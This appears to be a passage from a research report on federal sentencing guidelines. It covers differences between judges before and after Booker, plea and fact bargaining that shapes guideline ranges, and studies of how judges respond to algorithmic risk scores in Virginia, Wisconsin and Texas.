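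Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, used 77,201 real cases filed between 1981 and 1993 in 26 court offices that appeared to assign cases at random. They compared the average sentences of judges in the same office, counting acquittals and dismissals as zero months because courts assign cases before anyone knows how they will end.

Comparing judges' raw averages exaggerates the differences between them, because even identical judges will draw slightly different cases. In 1986–87 the raw gap between two judges in the same office was about 31 percent of the average sentence. In a simulation where every judge had the same sentencing habits, chance alone produced a gap of about 24 percent. Anderson and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to separate lasting differences between judges from chance differences in their cases.

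One study estimated that the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by 17 percent, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. In 1988–93, the early years of the guidelines, the difference was 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The decline was about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The results were similar when the comparison included only judges who served in both periods, and when it adjusted for the changing mix of crimes.

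The weighted-average model used earlier offers a way to estimate the guidelines' influence from such a decline. If two judges would choose 40 and 80 months on their own and each gives half the weight to a recommendation of 60, they impose 50 and 70, and the gap between them falls from 40 months to 20. With a weight of *w* on the recommendation, the gap shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its original size. A fall from 17 percent to 11 would correspond to a weight of about one-third, if the guidelines were the only thing that had changed.

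The guidelines may not explain all of the decline in differences between judges' sentences. Congress enacted severe mandatory minimums for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially to the decline. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not come under the guidelines, because the crimes were committed before they took effect or because judges were still holding the system unconstitutional. Before the guidelines, parole officials used a grid to set release dates, which may already have evened out the time prisoners served even though judges announced very different sentences.

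*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) compared 1984–85 with 1994–95 to avoid the transition years. Among 42 judges in nine cities who served in both periods, the share of variation in sentences that depended on the judge fell from 2.32 percent to 1.24 percent.

Such small percentages can correspond to large effects on individual defendants. The typical difference that a judge made was 7.87 months before the guidelines and 7.61 months under them. The judge's share nearly halved while the effect in months hardly changed, because sentences became longer and more varied overall. In a larger sample of 41 cities, the effect rose slightly, from 8.89 to 9.69 months. Whether the binding guidelines reduced differences between judges therefore depends partly on whether a gap of eight months matters less when the average sentence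 is longer.

The effect of the guidelines also varied by crime. Between the two periods, the judge's share of the variation fell from 7.5 to 4.6 percent in drug cases but rose from 5.9 to 10.4 percent in immigration cases and from 15.8 to 18.9 percent in robbery cases.

Hofer and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Sentencing Commission, call their measure the "tip of the iceberg". It detects judges who are generally harsh or lenient, but can miss differences that depend on the type of crime. If one judge is harsh on fraud and lenient on drugs, and a colleague is the opposite, their averages may be identical even though every defendant's sentence depends on which of them hears the case. Anderson and colleagues raise another doubt, as they judged that only three of 13 districts studied by Hofer's team and two earlier groups had consistently assigned cases at random.

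Both studies nevertheless found a smaller relative gap between judges when the range was binding. Judges still differed noticeably then, as we would expect, because they could choose a point within the range, depart from it and rule on disputed facts.

### Differences between judges after *Booker*

If the binding range had kept judges' sentences similar, making it advisory should have made them vary more from judge to judge. The first study to test this, by Ryan Scott, covered ten judges in the Boston courthouse. Yang reports that the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled in Scott's data. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the gap between the most lenient and the harshest judges grew to more than two years on average.

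The Boston judges responded differently to *Booker*. Some went below the range in about 16 percent of cases both before and after the decision, while others raised their rate to as much as 53 percent. The average departure rate for such a courthouse would be close to almost none of its judges' own rates. But Yang points out that ten judges in one city are too few to represent the country.

Yang's study was the first national one. In the 2013 draft, she matched more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges and relied on random assignment within courthouses. Before *Booker*, being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a defendant's sentence. (If judges' severity follows a bell curve, about one judge in six is at least that harsh.) After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, being assigned such a judge added 5.3 months. *Have Interjudge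 Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), the published version, uses almost 400,000 defendants and also finds that differences between judges doubled.

Converting these standard deviations to average gaps between judges makes them roughly comparable with the earlier figures. Assuming a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.6 months means that two judges differ by 2.9 months on average, and one of 5.3 months means that they differ by 6.0. Those gaps are 6 and 12 percent of the national average sentence of about 49 months. Anderson and colleagues estimated 17 percent just before the guidelines and 11 percent in the guidelines' first years. The studies used different samples and methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little. Still, the advisory system seems to have brought the gaps back to their level in the early guideline years,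 but not to the higher level before the guidelines.

The doubling also starts from an unusually low point, because Yang's period before *Booker* includes the years under the PROTECT Act, when judges' own departures were rarest. A study that began and ended in more typical years might have found a smaller increase.

A more serious objection is that judges did not cause all of the difference. Yang found that prosecutors appear to apply mandatory minimums depending on which judge has the case, perhaps by filing new charges after the court has assigned it. Suppose a prosecutor who draws a lenient judge adds a charge with a ten-year minimum. The judge's average sentence rises, and the judges in that courthouse look more alike than they are. If prosecutors instead save such charges for judges who welcome them, the gap between judges widens. Random assignment gives judges comparable cases at the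 start, but later charging decisions can make those cases differ.

The Commission's own 2012 report found signs that judges in the same district were diverging in how often they went below the range on their own initiative. Yang considers that evidence only suggestive, because the Commission did not account for differences in caseload and included districts that do not assign cases at random. The Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compares each judge's average percentage distance from the guideline minimum with the average for all judges in the same city. This corrects for some differences in caseload, since more serious cases have higher minimums. But judges rule on the facts that determine the minimum, so a judge who tends to reject disputed increases will have lower ranges and may appear to follow the guidelines closely.

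Researchers using similar data disagree about whether racial disparity in sentencing grew after *Booker*. *Free at Last?* (Yang 2015) found that the gap between Black and white defendants widened by two months, while a study excerpted in the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013) found no evidence of an increase.

In the weighted-average model, the gap between judges would double if all of them reduced the weight they gave the range from 0.6 to 0.2. The gap could also grow if some judges kept following the range while others largely stopped. The Boston figures fit the second explanation better, so the average weight is a poor predictor of what any particular judge will do when the recommendation becomes optional.

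### Judges who never worked under a binding range

Some judges who kept following the range after 2005 may have done so out of habit. If so, judges appointed after *Booker*, who never sentenced anyone under the binding rule, should follow the range less closely than earlier-appointed colleagues in the same courthouse.

Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* appear "less anchored to the Guidelines" than judges with experience of the binding system. She also found that female judges and Democratic appointees were more likely to use the discretion that *Booker* gave them. Politics is unlikely to explain the result for new judges, because George W. Bush appointed nearly all of them in the years her 2013 draft covers, and Republican appointees have tended to sentence more severely than Democratic ones.

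The finding fits with Fischman and Schanzenbach's result that judges appointed before the guidelines existed departed more often than later appointees. Judges who learned to sentence under the binding range seem to have been more attached to it than those who learned before or after. People may keep using a recommendation the way they first learned to use it, even if the rule changes.

Other explanations are possible. New judges were younger and less experienced in general, and presidents may have chosen people with different views of punishment. Many new judges had also formed habits under the binding guidelines as prosecutors or defense lawyers, but that would tend to hide an effect of habit rather than create one.

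Judges' own overrides rose after *Gall*, but their share was only about six points higher in 2024 than in the first years after the decision, and it fell slightly in 2025. If habit were the main thing keeping judges near the range, the share should have risen much more as older judges retired. Unless something else was moving judges back toward the range, the loss of the old habit can account for only a few points. New judges may also form their own habit under the advisory system, since they too start every sentencing from the range.

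## How plea bargains and fact-finding shape the range before sentencing

Judges and lawyers can avoid a recommendation without departing from it. If they change one of the inputs to the score, the range moves, and a sentence outside the original range can count as compliance. Departure statistics compare the sentence with the final range in the court's file, so they don't show these changes.

### Choosing the charge

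Under the federal guidelines, a prosecutor often can't change the range by dropping a charge, because the judge has to score what the defendant did, including conduct outside the charges. The choice of charge matters most when a count carries its own statutory minimum or maximum.

Our bank robber's range of 57 to 71 months depended on the prosecutor's decision not to bring a separate firearms charge. A conviction for brandishing a gun during a violent crime carries at least seven years in prison, served after the robbery sentence. To avoid punishing him twice for the gun, the court would then leave out the five levels for it, and his robbery range would drop to 33 to 41 months. The lowest recommended total would be 117 months, 60 more than without the charge. Yet a 57-month sentence without the charge is still recorded as within range.

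A low statutory maximum can reduce the recommendation, because a maximum below the bottom of the guideline range replaces the range. In one kind of bargain, a drug dealer pleads guilty only to using a telephone in a drug crime, an offense with a four-year maximum. A category II dealer at offense level 29 would normally face at least 97 months, but on the telephone count his guideline sentence is 48 months.

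Lawyers in the states had already adapted to guidelines in this way. Schulhofer and Nagel (1989), in *Negotiated Pleas Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, describe an official evaluation of Minnesota's system, which began in 1980. Between 1978 and 1982, bargains over the sentence fell from 60 to 26 percent of cases, while bargains over the charge rose from 21 to 31 percent. A study in Pennsylvania found that convictions shifted toward less serious offenses after the state adopted guidelines, especially in cities, where the new recommendations were probably harsher than past practice. Vance (2009) wrote in *Displaced Discretion* that few studies had yet examined whether guidelines moved discretion from judges to prosecutors.

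### Agreeing on the facts

Charge bargains are imprecise. Gleeson (2008) points out in *Policing Sentence Bargains* that drug and violent cases offer few lesser counts to choose from, and that a lesser count only caps the sentence. Parties who want a particular range can get closer to it by agreeing on facts. The encyclopedia entry *Guilty Plea* defines fact bargaining as a deal in which the prosecutor accepts the defendant's version of events or keeps aggravating facts from the court.

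Suppose the police arrest a man with 600 grams of powder cocaine. He once served a two-year sentence, which puts him in category II and also rules out the relief from mandatory minimums that Congress allows some drug defendants with lighter records. He pleads guilty, and the parties agree that he is responsible for 450 grams. Under the 2025 Manual, that one fact has these effects:

| | 600 grams | 450 grams |
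|---|---|---|
| Base offense level | 24 | 22 |
| Acceptance of responsibility | −3 | −3 |
| Final offense level | 21 | 19 |
| Range in the grid | 41–51 months | 33–41 months |
| Mandatory minimum | 60 months | None |
| Recommended sentence | 60 months | 33–41 months |

The agreement lowers the bottom of the recommendation by 27 months. If the judge imposes 36 months, the Commission records a within-range sentence, and the judge has no departure to explain. But unless the defendant helped the prosecution, the law would have required at least 60 months for the cocaine he actually had.

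Loss works the same way in fraud cases. If the parties in the $1.6 million fraud described earlier agree that the victims lost $1.4 million, the range drops one step, to 27–33 months. Parties can also leave out an enhancement, such as the one for the robber's pistol.

A fact the parties agree on may be true. Prosecutors may be unable to prove the higher drug weight, and honest accountants can disagree about a loss. The case file usually doesn't show whether the parties settled a real dispute or chose the number that gave them the range they wanted.

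### When a statute replaces the range

In the cocaine example, the 60-month minimum is above the top of the grid's range, so it becomes the guideline sentence. If a mandatory minimum falls inside the range, it becomes the bottom of the range. Either way, the judge has less choice than the grid alone would allow, and a sentence at the statutory minimum counts as following the guidelines.

When a defendant's only conviction is for using a firearm in a violent or drug crime, the statute supplies the recommendation, as it does for the identity theft convictions described earlier. Here, though, the statute sets a minimum, and the judge may impose a longer sentence. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counted 108 such defendants in the first half of fiscal 2026. Eighty received a within-range sentence, 21 received more, and the seven who received less had all given substantial assistance.

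Mandatory minimums also make bargaining more valuable. Under the grid alone, reducing the quantity from 600 to 450 grams lowers the bottom of the range by eight months. Avoiding the mandatory minimum lowers it by another 19 months.

### Binding pleas and arranged sentences

The parties can also settle the sentence itself through a binding plea. If the judge rejects the deal, the defendant may withdraw the guilty plea. Until recently the Commission published plea data only for sentences outside the guideline range. The form that courts began using in November 2025 also covers sentences inside it, and the first results, which are preliminary, give these rates:

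| How the case ended | Cases | Within range |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea without an agreement | 8,707 | 79.5% |
| Binding plea agreement | 3,424 | 52.0% |
| Trial | 590 | 49.7% |
| Non-binding plea agreement | 11,993 | 47.0% |

Sentences fell within the range most often when the parties had made no agreement. The reason may be the type of crime rather than bargaining, since the table doesn't separate crimes by type, and immigration cases, which usually end within the range, may be especially common among cases without an agreement. Still, plea agreements preceded 78 percent of the sentences outside the range, compared with 48 percent of those inside it.

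Many of these agreements left the sentence open, so they do not show that the parties arranged it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's attribution table for fiscal 2025 is more specific, because it lists what courts gave as the source of each of the 32,057 sentences outside the range:

| Source of the sentence | Cases |
|---|---|
| Binding plea | 4,649 |
| Another plea agreement for a sentence outside the range | 5,692 |
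| Prosecutor's promise in a plea agreement not to oppose one | 380 |
| Defense motion that the prosecution opposed | 7,327 |
| No plea term or motion from either side | 5,506 |

The table above leaves out several other sources, such as substantial assistance and motions the prosecution made or accepted. Courts could also list more than one source for the same sentence, so the rows cannot be added together. Plea agreements on the sentence accounted for between 18 and 33 percent of the sentences outside the range.

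The last two rows cover no more than 40 percent of these sentences, and courts gave no information for another 6 percent. So in at least 54 percent of cases, the prosecution asked for the sentence outside the range, agreed to it, or chose not to oppose it.

In the 2026 data, the count of judges' own overrides also appears to include some plea deals. Of 4,510 below-range sentences that the government had not requested, 322 followed binding pleas, which require the government's agreement. Some of those pleas may have allowed a range of sentences, from which the judge chose a low one. Others may reflect mistakes on the forms. Either way, the parties at least partly determined about 7 percent of these apparent overrides.

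### Nagel and Schulhofer's field studies

Official records can show that a deal existed, but researchers have to look behind the facts the parties agreed on to see whether it evaded the guidelines. Ilene Nagel, a member of the Sentencing Commission, and the law professor Stephen Schulhofer did this in the system's first years. Their first study covered the fifteen months before *Mistretta* in four districts, which they did not choose at random. They found that most cases complied with the guidelines but lawyers evaded them in "an identifiable minority". Some lawyers bargained over the date of the offense, since crimes committed before November 1987 were not subject to the guidelines.

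After *Mistretta* they visited more districts. Lynch (2019) dates this data collection to 1989–1993. Their article *A Tale of Three Cities* (1992), in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Reprint Series*, describes the method. Before each visit, they read 50 to 150 recent case files and picked out suspicious ones. For example, the parties might have agreed on a smaller drug quantity than the presentence report gave, or the prosecutor might have dropped a gun charge even though the description of the crime mentioned a gun. They then interviewed prosecutors, defense lawyers, probation officers and, in most districts, judges, promising them confidentiality.

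In "District D", the chief prosecutor enforced the guidelines strictly, and prosecutors needed his approval to drop a gun charge. Evasion was infrequent, but prosecutors could still use substantial-assistance motions flexibly, and they demanded less help from defendants they found sympathetic. One prosecutor filed such a motion for a college student who had sold cocaine and had very little information to offer, partly because he thought the guidelines were "out of whack for this guy".

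In "District E", resistance started with the judges. At least one publicly told probation officers to accept the parties' facts and ignore other relevant conduct, which violated the guidelines. Judges there also gave the two-level credit for accepting responsibility to between a third and a half of defendants who had gone to trial, compared with about a fifth nationally. Nagel and Schulhofer could not interview these judges, so this part of their account relies on files and other people's reports.

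The usual estimate of how often parties evaded the guidelines is rough. Reutter, in *‘Fictional Pleas’ and ‘Hidden Departures’*, cites a figure of 20 to 30 percent of cases from an unnamed study done before *Booker*. That figure is compatible with the minority of cases Nagel and Schulhofer describe, but their method was better suited to learning how evasion works than to measuring how common it is, because they looked for suspicious files and lawyers had reason to be discreet. They concluded that most of the evasion involved drug distribution, where mandatory minimums gave both sides a reason to bargain.

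In 2001, 63.9 percent of federal sentences were within the range. If the parties had evaded the guidelines in roughly 20 to 30 percent of cases, and all of those sentences had counted as within range, only 34 to 44 percent of sentences would have fallen inside a range based on the real facts. The true share must have been higher, because some evasion took the form of substantial-assistance departures, which the Commission already counted as outside the range.

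### Judges who change the score

Judges can use the same method without a deal, since they rule on disputed facts. Suppose a judge in 2004 thinks our robber deserves 48 months, and the evidence leaves some doubt about whether his pistol was real. The PROTECT Act had made an open departure risky, but a court of appeals would have overturned a finding of fact only if it was clearly wrong. If the judge finds that the pistol was a toy, the range becomes 46–57 months and the 48-month sentence needs no departure.

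Max Schanzenbach and Emerson Tiller (2008) looked for this behavior in the federal courts. Bushway and colleagues summarize the study as finding that judges manipulate charges when deviating from the guidelines is relatively difficult. Federal judges do not bring charges, so in practice they do this mainly through the findings that set the offense level.

The drop in judges' own departures after the PROTECT Act, when the guidelines were still binding, may partly reflect a change in fact-finding rather than greater compliance. The Act gave judges more reason to reach the same sentence through the score, so they may have replaced some departures with findings of fact that favored the defendant. The national rates cannot show how often this happened.

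### How much the checks catch

The main safeguard is the probation officer, who calculates the range independently and has no stake in the deal. Under the guidelines, stipulations must also be accurate, and judges are to base sentences on the actual facts. A judge may reject a charge bargain if the remaining charges don't adequately reflect the seriousness of the crime.

A prosecutor in District D described one of his cases to Nagel and Schulhofer. He had charged a defendant with a powder cocaine conspiracy and left out the fact that some of the drug was crack, which gave a range of roughly 63 to 78 months. The probation officer noticed the crack and recalculated the range at about 150 months. The prosecutor then filed a substantial-assistance motion, and the defendant ended up in the range the parties had originally agreed on. Because of the officer's recalculation, a sentence that would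 have appeared to comply with the guidelines was recorded as a departure.

Such checks work only if judges are willing to act on them. In District E, judges seldom overrode the parties' agreed facts. More recent evidence concerns plea agreements and recommended sentences, not individual facts. Reutter reports a 2023 study by Jeffrey Bellin and a colleague in which judges accepted every plea agreement in the sample. They departed from the parties' recommended sentences in about a third of cases, and went lower in all but one of those. In 236 other cases that Merchant collected, judges followed the parties' recommendations in all but two. The crimes in Merchant's cases are unusual because they have no guideline of their own. Still, in at least 26 percent of the child-abuse cases, the parties agreed on, and judges applied, a guideline that Merchant considered wrong for the actual crime.

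These samples suggest that judges rarely undo a lenient bargain and, when they disagree with the parties, usually want a shorter sentence. Neither the attribution table nor the new plea table shows how often a judge rejects an agreed drug weight or loss amount.

Maryland has a weaker check because the lawyers who bargain over the sentence often produce the score as well. According to Bushway and colleagues, the lawyers on both sides typically prepare the worksheets and use them as the basis for plea negotiations, and both are expected to agree to the final version.

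### What a comparison of final ranges misses

Suppose police arrest two men with similar records, each with 600 grams of cocaine. One prosecutor charges the full amount, and the defendant gets the mandatory 60 months. The other agrees to 450 grams, and the defendant gets 36. Both sentences follow the guidelines, so a researcher who compared each sentence with its own range would find no disparity, even though one man got two more years for the same conduct.

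Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi raise this objection to studies of racial disparity that compare defendants with the same final offense level. If prosecutors charge Black defendants more severely, or agree to fewer facts in their favor, the range already includes that difference, and adjusting for the range removes it from the measured disparity. They argue for starting the comparison at arrest, before lawyers shape the case. However, police may describe the crime inaccurately in arrest records, and some evidence appears only later.

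The same objection applies to the study of deference. A judge who imposes 36 months on the second man has followed the recommendation, but the prosecutor and the defense lawyer decided what it would be.

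## What the record predicts for algorithmic scores

Many judges also receive a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. The score usually comes from a checklist that assigns points for facts such as age and past convictions, so it resembles the sentencing grid. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states where courts used such tools at sentencing. Researchers have measured how judges respond to risk scores, so we can check whether the lessons of the guidelines also apply to them.

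### Five predictions

The history of sentencing guidelines suggests five predictions about other scores, and each could turn out to be false.

| Prediction | Basis in sentencing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A score loses its hold slowly, and only partly, when people may ignore it | Judges' own overrides rose for years after *Booker*, to about a quarter of cases | Its influence disappears within a few years |
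| Overrides cluster where users think the rule is wrong | Judges often reject the child pornography and fraud ranges | Overrides have nothing to do with the merits of the rule |
| Users rely less on a score in the kinds of case they know well | Wrong worksheets had little clear effect in Maryland's property cases | Experienced users respond as much as novices |
| Users adjust the inputs when an open override is costly | Lawyers and judges settled on facts that gave the range they wanted | Inputs stay accurate where overrides are costly |
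| A high override rate can coexist with strong influence | A judge can move a long way toward the range and still stop outside it | Scores that people often override never change decisions |

The prediction about experience has the weakest support, because worksheet errors changed sentences even in drug cases, which Maryland's courts handled most often. The last prediction is the easiest to confirm, since one clear example would be enough.

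### How a risk score differs from the federal range

Federal judges have life tenure, so they don't risk their jobs by ignoring the range. Most other people who receive scores answer to a boss or an electorate, so they will probably follow a score more often than federal judges follow the range, at least when following it protects them from blame.

Federal judges also hear from two lawyers before they decide, and the defense lawyer usually argues for a lower sentence. Someone who sees a score and no competing proposal has less to weigh against it, so adherence should be higher outside the courtroom.

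The duty to give reasons and the possibility of appeal discourage federal judges from sentencing outside the guideline range. People who can ignore an algorithmic score without explaining themselves will therefore probably do so more often than judges depart from the range.

A guideline range recommends a fitting punishment, while a risk score only predicts an event. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think his age makes him less blameworthy. Judges are therefore likely to follow risk scores less often than guideline ranges, even when they trust the prediction. The difference should matter less in bail decisions, where the law in some places allows judges to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest.

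Finally, a sentencing range leaves room for disagreement. Two judges who favor 58 and 70 months for our bank robber can both stay inside his range of 57 to 71. A recommendation to release or detain someone leaves no such room, which should lower judges' agreement with it. But with only two options, a judge who never sees the recommendation will often match it by chance, so the measured rate of agreement could still be high.

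### Virginia's risk score

After Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes, it set a goal of keeping a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. In July 2002 its courts began using a risk score statewide to choose which ones. The score applies to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison.

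A prosecutor or probation officer adds up the points on the same set of worksheets used for the guidelines. In the original version, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more prior incarcerations added only nine. If the total was below a cutoff, the preparer checked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative to jail was probation or another community sentence, and for someone facing prison it could also be a shorter term in jail.

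Judges in Virginia face almost no consequences for ignoring a risk score that recommends an alternative punishment. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission counts the sentence as full agreement with the guidelines whether the judge imposes the alternative or a term of incarceration inside the ordinary range. The state's concurrence rate of about 80 percent therefore does not show whether judges follow the risk score.

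Stevenson and Doleac found that judges diverted 44 percent of the defendants whose box was checked and 16 percent of those whose box was not. Most of that 28-point gap could be agreement, since judges would have treated many low-risk defendants more leniently anyway. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, they compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff and received it with nearly alike defendants who scored just above the cutoff and did not.

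Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer. In a later *Online Appendix*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) put the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, against an average sentence of 10.7 months. The true difference could plausibly be anything from about five days to more than three months. Still, the checked box appears to have changed sentences even though judges declined to follow it more than half the time. This fits the prediction that a recommendation can influence judges who often override it, though an effect of this size is moderate at best.

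### Which of Virginia's recommendations judges rejected

Judges' overrides varied with defendants' age, as we would expect if judges disagreed with the rule. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, the diversion rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher for those under 23 than for older ones. The appendix shows that the younger defendants' sentences were also about 23 percent shorter.

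Stevenson and Doleac doubt that judges were simply underestimating how often young people reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, but under this score it counted toward a harsher sentence. The researchers estimated that adopting the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, roughly a quarter of the 15-point increase that would have occurred if judges had followed the score completely.

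Bias is a plausible explanation for one pattern in the overrides. Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Facts missing from the data may explain some of the difference, but a judge's objection to the formula would not obviously produce it. A count of overrides would not distinguish bias from principled disagreement.

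The evidence on whether experience makes judges rely less on scores is inconclusive. Virginia used a separate risk score for sex offenders, who made up only 3 percent of felony defendants. Crossing its lowest cutoff lengthened sentences by about 34 percent, compared with 23 percent for the nonviolent score. The larger effect is consistent with judges relying more on a score in unfamiliar cases, but the two scores led to different recommendations, and crossing either cutoff changed the chance of incarceration by the same 6 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac also checked whether more experienced judges responded less to the nonviolent score and found no dependable pattern.

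People do not seem to have manipulated the nonviolent score. If officers had slanted the facts to get defendants under the cutoff, unusually many scores should have fallen just below it, and the defendants on either side should have differed in age, record or offense. The researchers found neither sign, but bunching is hard to detect here because the scores were unevenly spread. This fits the prediction about inputs, since a judge who could freely ignore the box had no need to change the score.

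However, officers completed the risk score for only about 70 percent of defendants who appeared eligible. Some of the others were ineligible for reasons the data did not show. The state commission's staff told the researchers that officers were less likely to complete the score when the parties had already agreed on a specific sentence. When officers skipped the score in those cases, the lawyers didn't need to bargain over its inputs.

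### Where the guidelines were a poor guide

Virginia's risk score lost most of its measurable influence within a few years, while the federal range kept much of its influence for two decades after judges gained the right to disregard it. In Virginia, the jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and was already smaller in the two-year window that began one year later. In most later periods, the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent later.

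An effect too small to detect statistically may still exist, but the contrast with the federal guidelines is large. One explanation is that Virginia's judges never had to follow the risk score, so they never formed the habit that seems to have kept some federal judges near the range. They also didn't have to write an explanation or worry about an appeal. Training and novelty may have made the box more noticeable at first. If these explanations are right, the slow decline after *Booker* is a useful guide to scores that were once compulsory, but not to scores that were always optional.

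Judges may also have found the score uninformative. In the appendix's comparisons of a defendant who committed a new felony with one who did not, the score ranked the first as riskier about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The researchers' own machine-learning model, which used more data and a more flexible formula, reached only 59 percent. A judge who stopped consulting such a weak predictor was not necessarily making a mistake.

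After Virginia introduced its sex offender score, sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent relative to other crimes, even though the score could only make the recommendation harsher. A high score raised the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent, and a low score left the range alone. Judges apparently took a low score as a sign that a defendant was safe. In interviews, several said they could point to a low score to justify a lenient sentence that might otherwise cause public outrage.

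Something similar happened with nonviolent offenders. The score was meant to divert people from jail and prison, but the overall incarceration rate did not change. Sentences became shorter for low-risk defendants and longer for high-risk ones, even though the recommended range for high-risk defendants had not changed. The federal departure rates gave no reason to expect judges to respond so strongly to a high-risk score that came with no recommendation for a longer sentence.

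In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again conclude that the risk score did not detectably improve public safety and did not reduce incarceration.

### A 70 percent agreement rate in Wisconsin

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges who receive algorithmic advice. They report that in one randomized trial, judges who saw a pretrial risk score followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. The underlying numbers do not support reading this figure as a direct measure of adherence.

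*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, combines nine facts about age and criminal history, and a separate formula converts its results into a recommendation. The researchers calculated a recommendation in all 1,891 cases but showed it to the judge in only about half, chosen at random.

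| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when it was a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Matched when it was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

In this version of the study, judges agreed 70 percent of the time with recommendations they had not seen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a later version, which may count the decisions differently. But on these figures, nearly all of the apparent adherence is agreement that would have existed without the score.

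Much of that agreement could be due to chance. The judge gave signature bonds in about 75 percent of the cases without a visible score, and the formula recommended them in about 64 percent. If the judge's decisions had been unrelated to the formula's recommendations, the two would still have matched 57 percent of the time.

The score's influence is the difference between the columns, 5.6 percentage points. Seeing the recommendation removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements. That is close to the weight of 0.2 from the Maryland worksheets for drug cases, although a choice between two options is not strictly comparable with a number of months.

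When shown the score, the judge rejected 48 percent of recommendations for cash bail but only 11 percent of those for a signature bond. The judge seems to have thought the formula too severe, and the results support that view. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the formula in every case would have led to more errors than the judge made, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Showing the judge the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions.

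*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found little overall effect. It reported tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men it rated as risky, so small average effects may result from larger ones that offset each other. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomized trial in Utah to look for a better version of the same instrument.

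Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a large language model, which made worse decisions than the judge. This result bears on the model's accuracy but doesn't show how judges would treat its advice. Unlike a points total, a language model can attach a fluent explanation to a recommendation. This might make judges more willing to follow it, but it also gives them something specific to disagree with.

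### When a score gives judges cover

Other bail decisions suggest that a recommendation can matter much more than it did in Wisconsin. A study by Albright examined a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In cases that could have gone either way, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. If judges would have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases without a recommendation, they would have been lenient in 65 to 70 with one.

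The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Wisconsin trial. The trial averaged over easy and hard cases, and a recommendation is unlikely to change a decision that is already obvious.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases a defendant on official advice can share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. The public can see that mistake, but nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. This matches what Virginia's judges said about low-risk sex offenders. It also suggests that federal judges, whom voters cannot remove, are a poor guide to how much people with less secure jobs will use a score to protect themselves.

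Interviews with judges show less uniform behavior. One interview study, summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that judges differ widely in how closely they follow algorithmic recommendations, and that individual judges follow them inconsistently for different types of defendants. The study attributes some of their resistance to the organizations they work in. In a statewide survey of Virginia judges that Stevenson and Doleac cite, about half said they always or almost always considered the risk score, while 38 percent said they relied mainly on their own experience.

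Judges in the Boston courthouse diverged in much the same way after *Booker*. In Virginia, racial disparities did not detectably change statewide when the state introduced the score, but they grew among the judges who seemed to respond to it most.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. They also cite an analysis of 22 studies, which found that incarceration fell after courts adopted risk tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. At that ratio, an incarceration rate of 50 percent would fall to about 39 percent, which is not a small change. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the better-designed trial in Wisconsin deserves more weight.

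### Do judges already follow formulas?

If judges' decisions follow simple rules, a score might match them closely without changing them. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how rule-like judges are, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, most of them in relatively serious misdemeanor cases. The magistrates recommended either a personal bond, which allows release without payment, or a cash bail amount.

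The researchers built short decision trees for each magistrate. Each tree predicts the magistrate's decision from the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has other cases pending or is younger than a certain age. With at most five questions per prediction, the trees reproduced between 75 and 100 percent of a magistrate's decisions, and at least 85 percent for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

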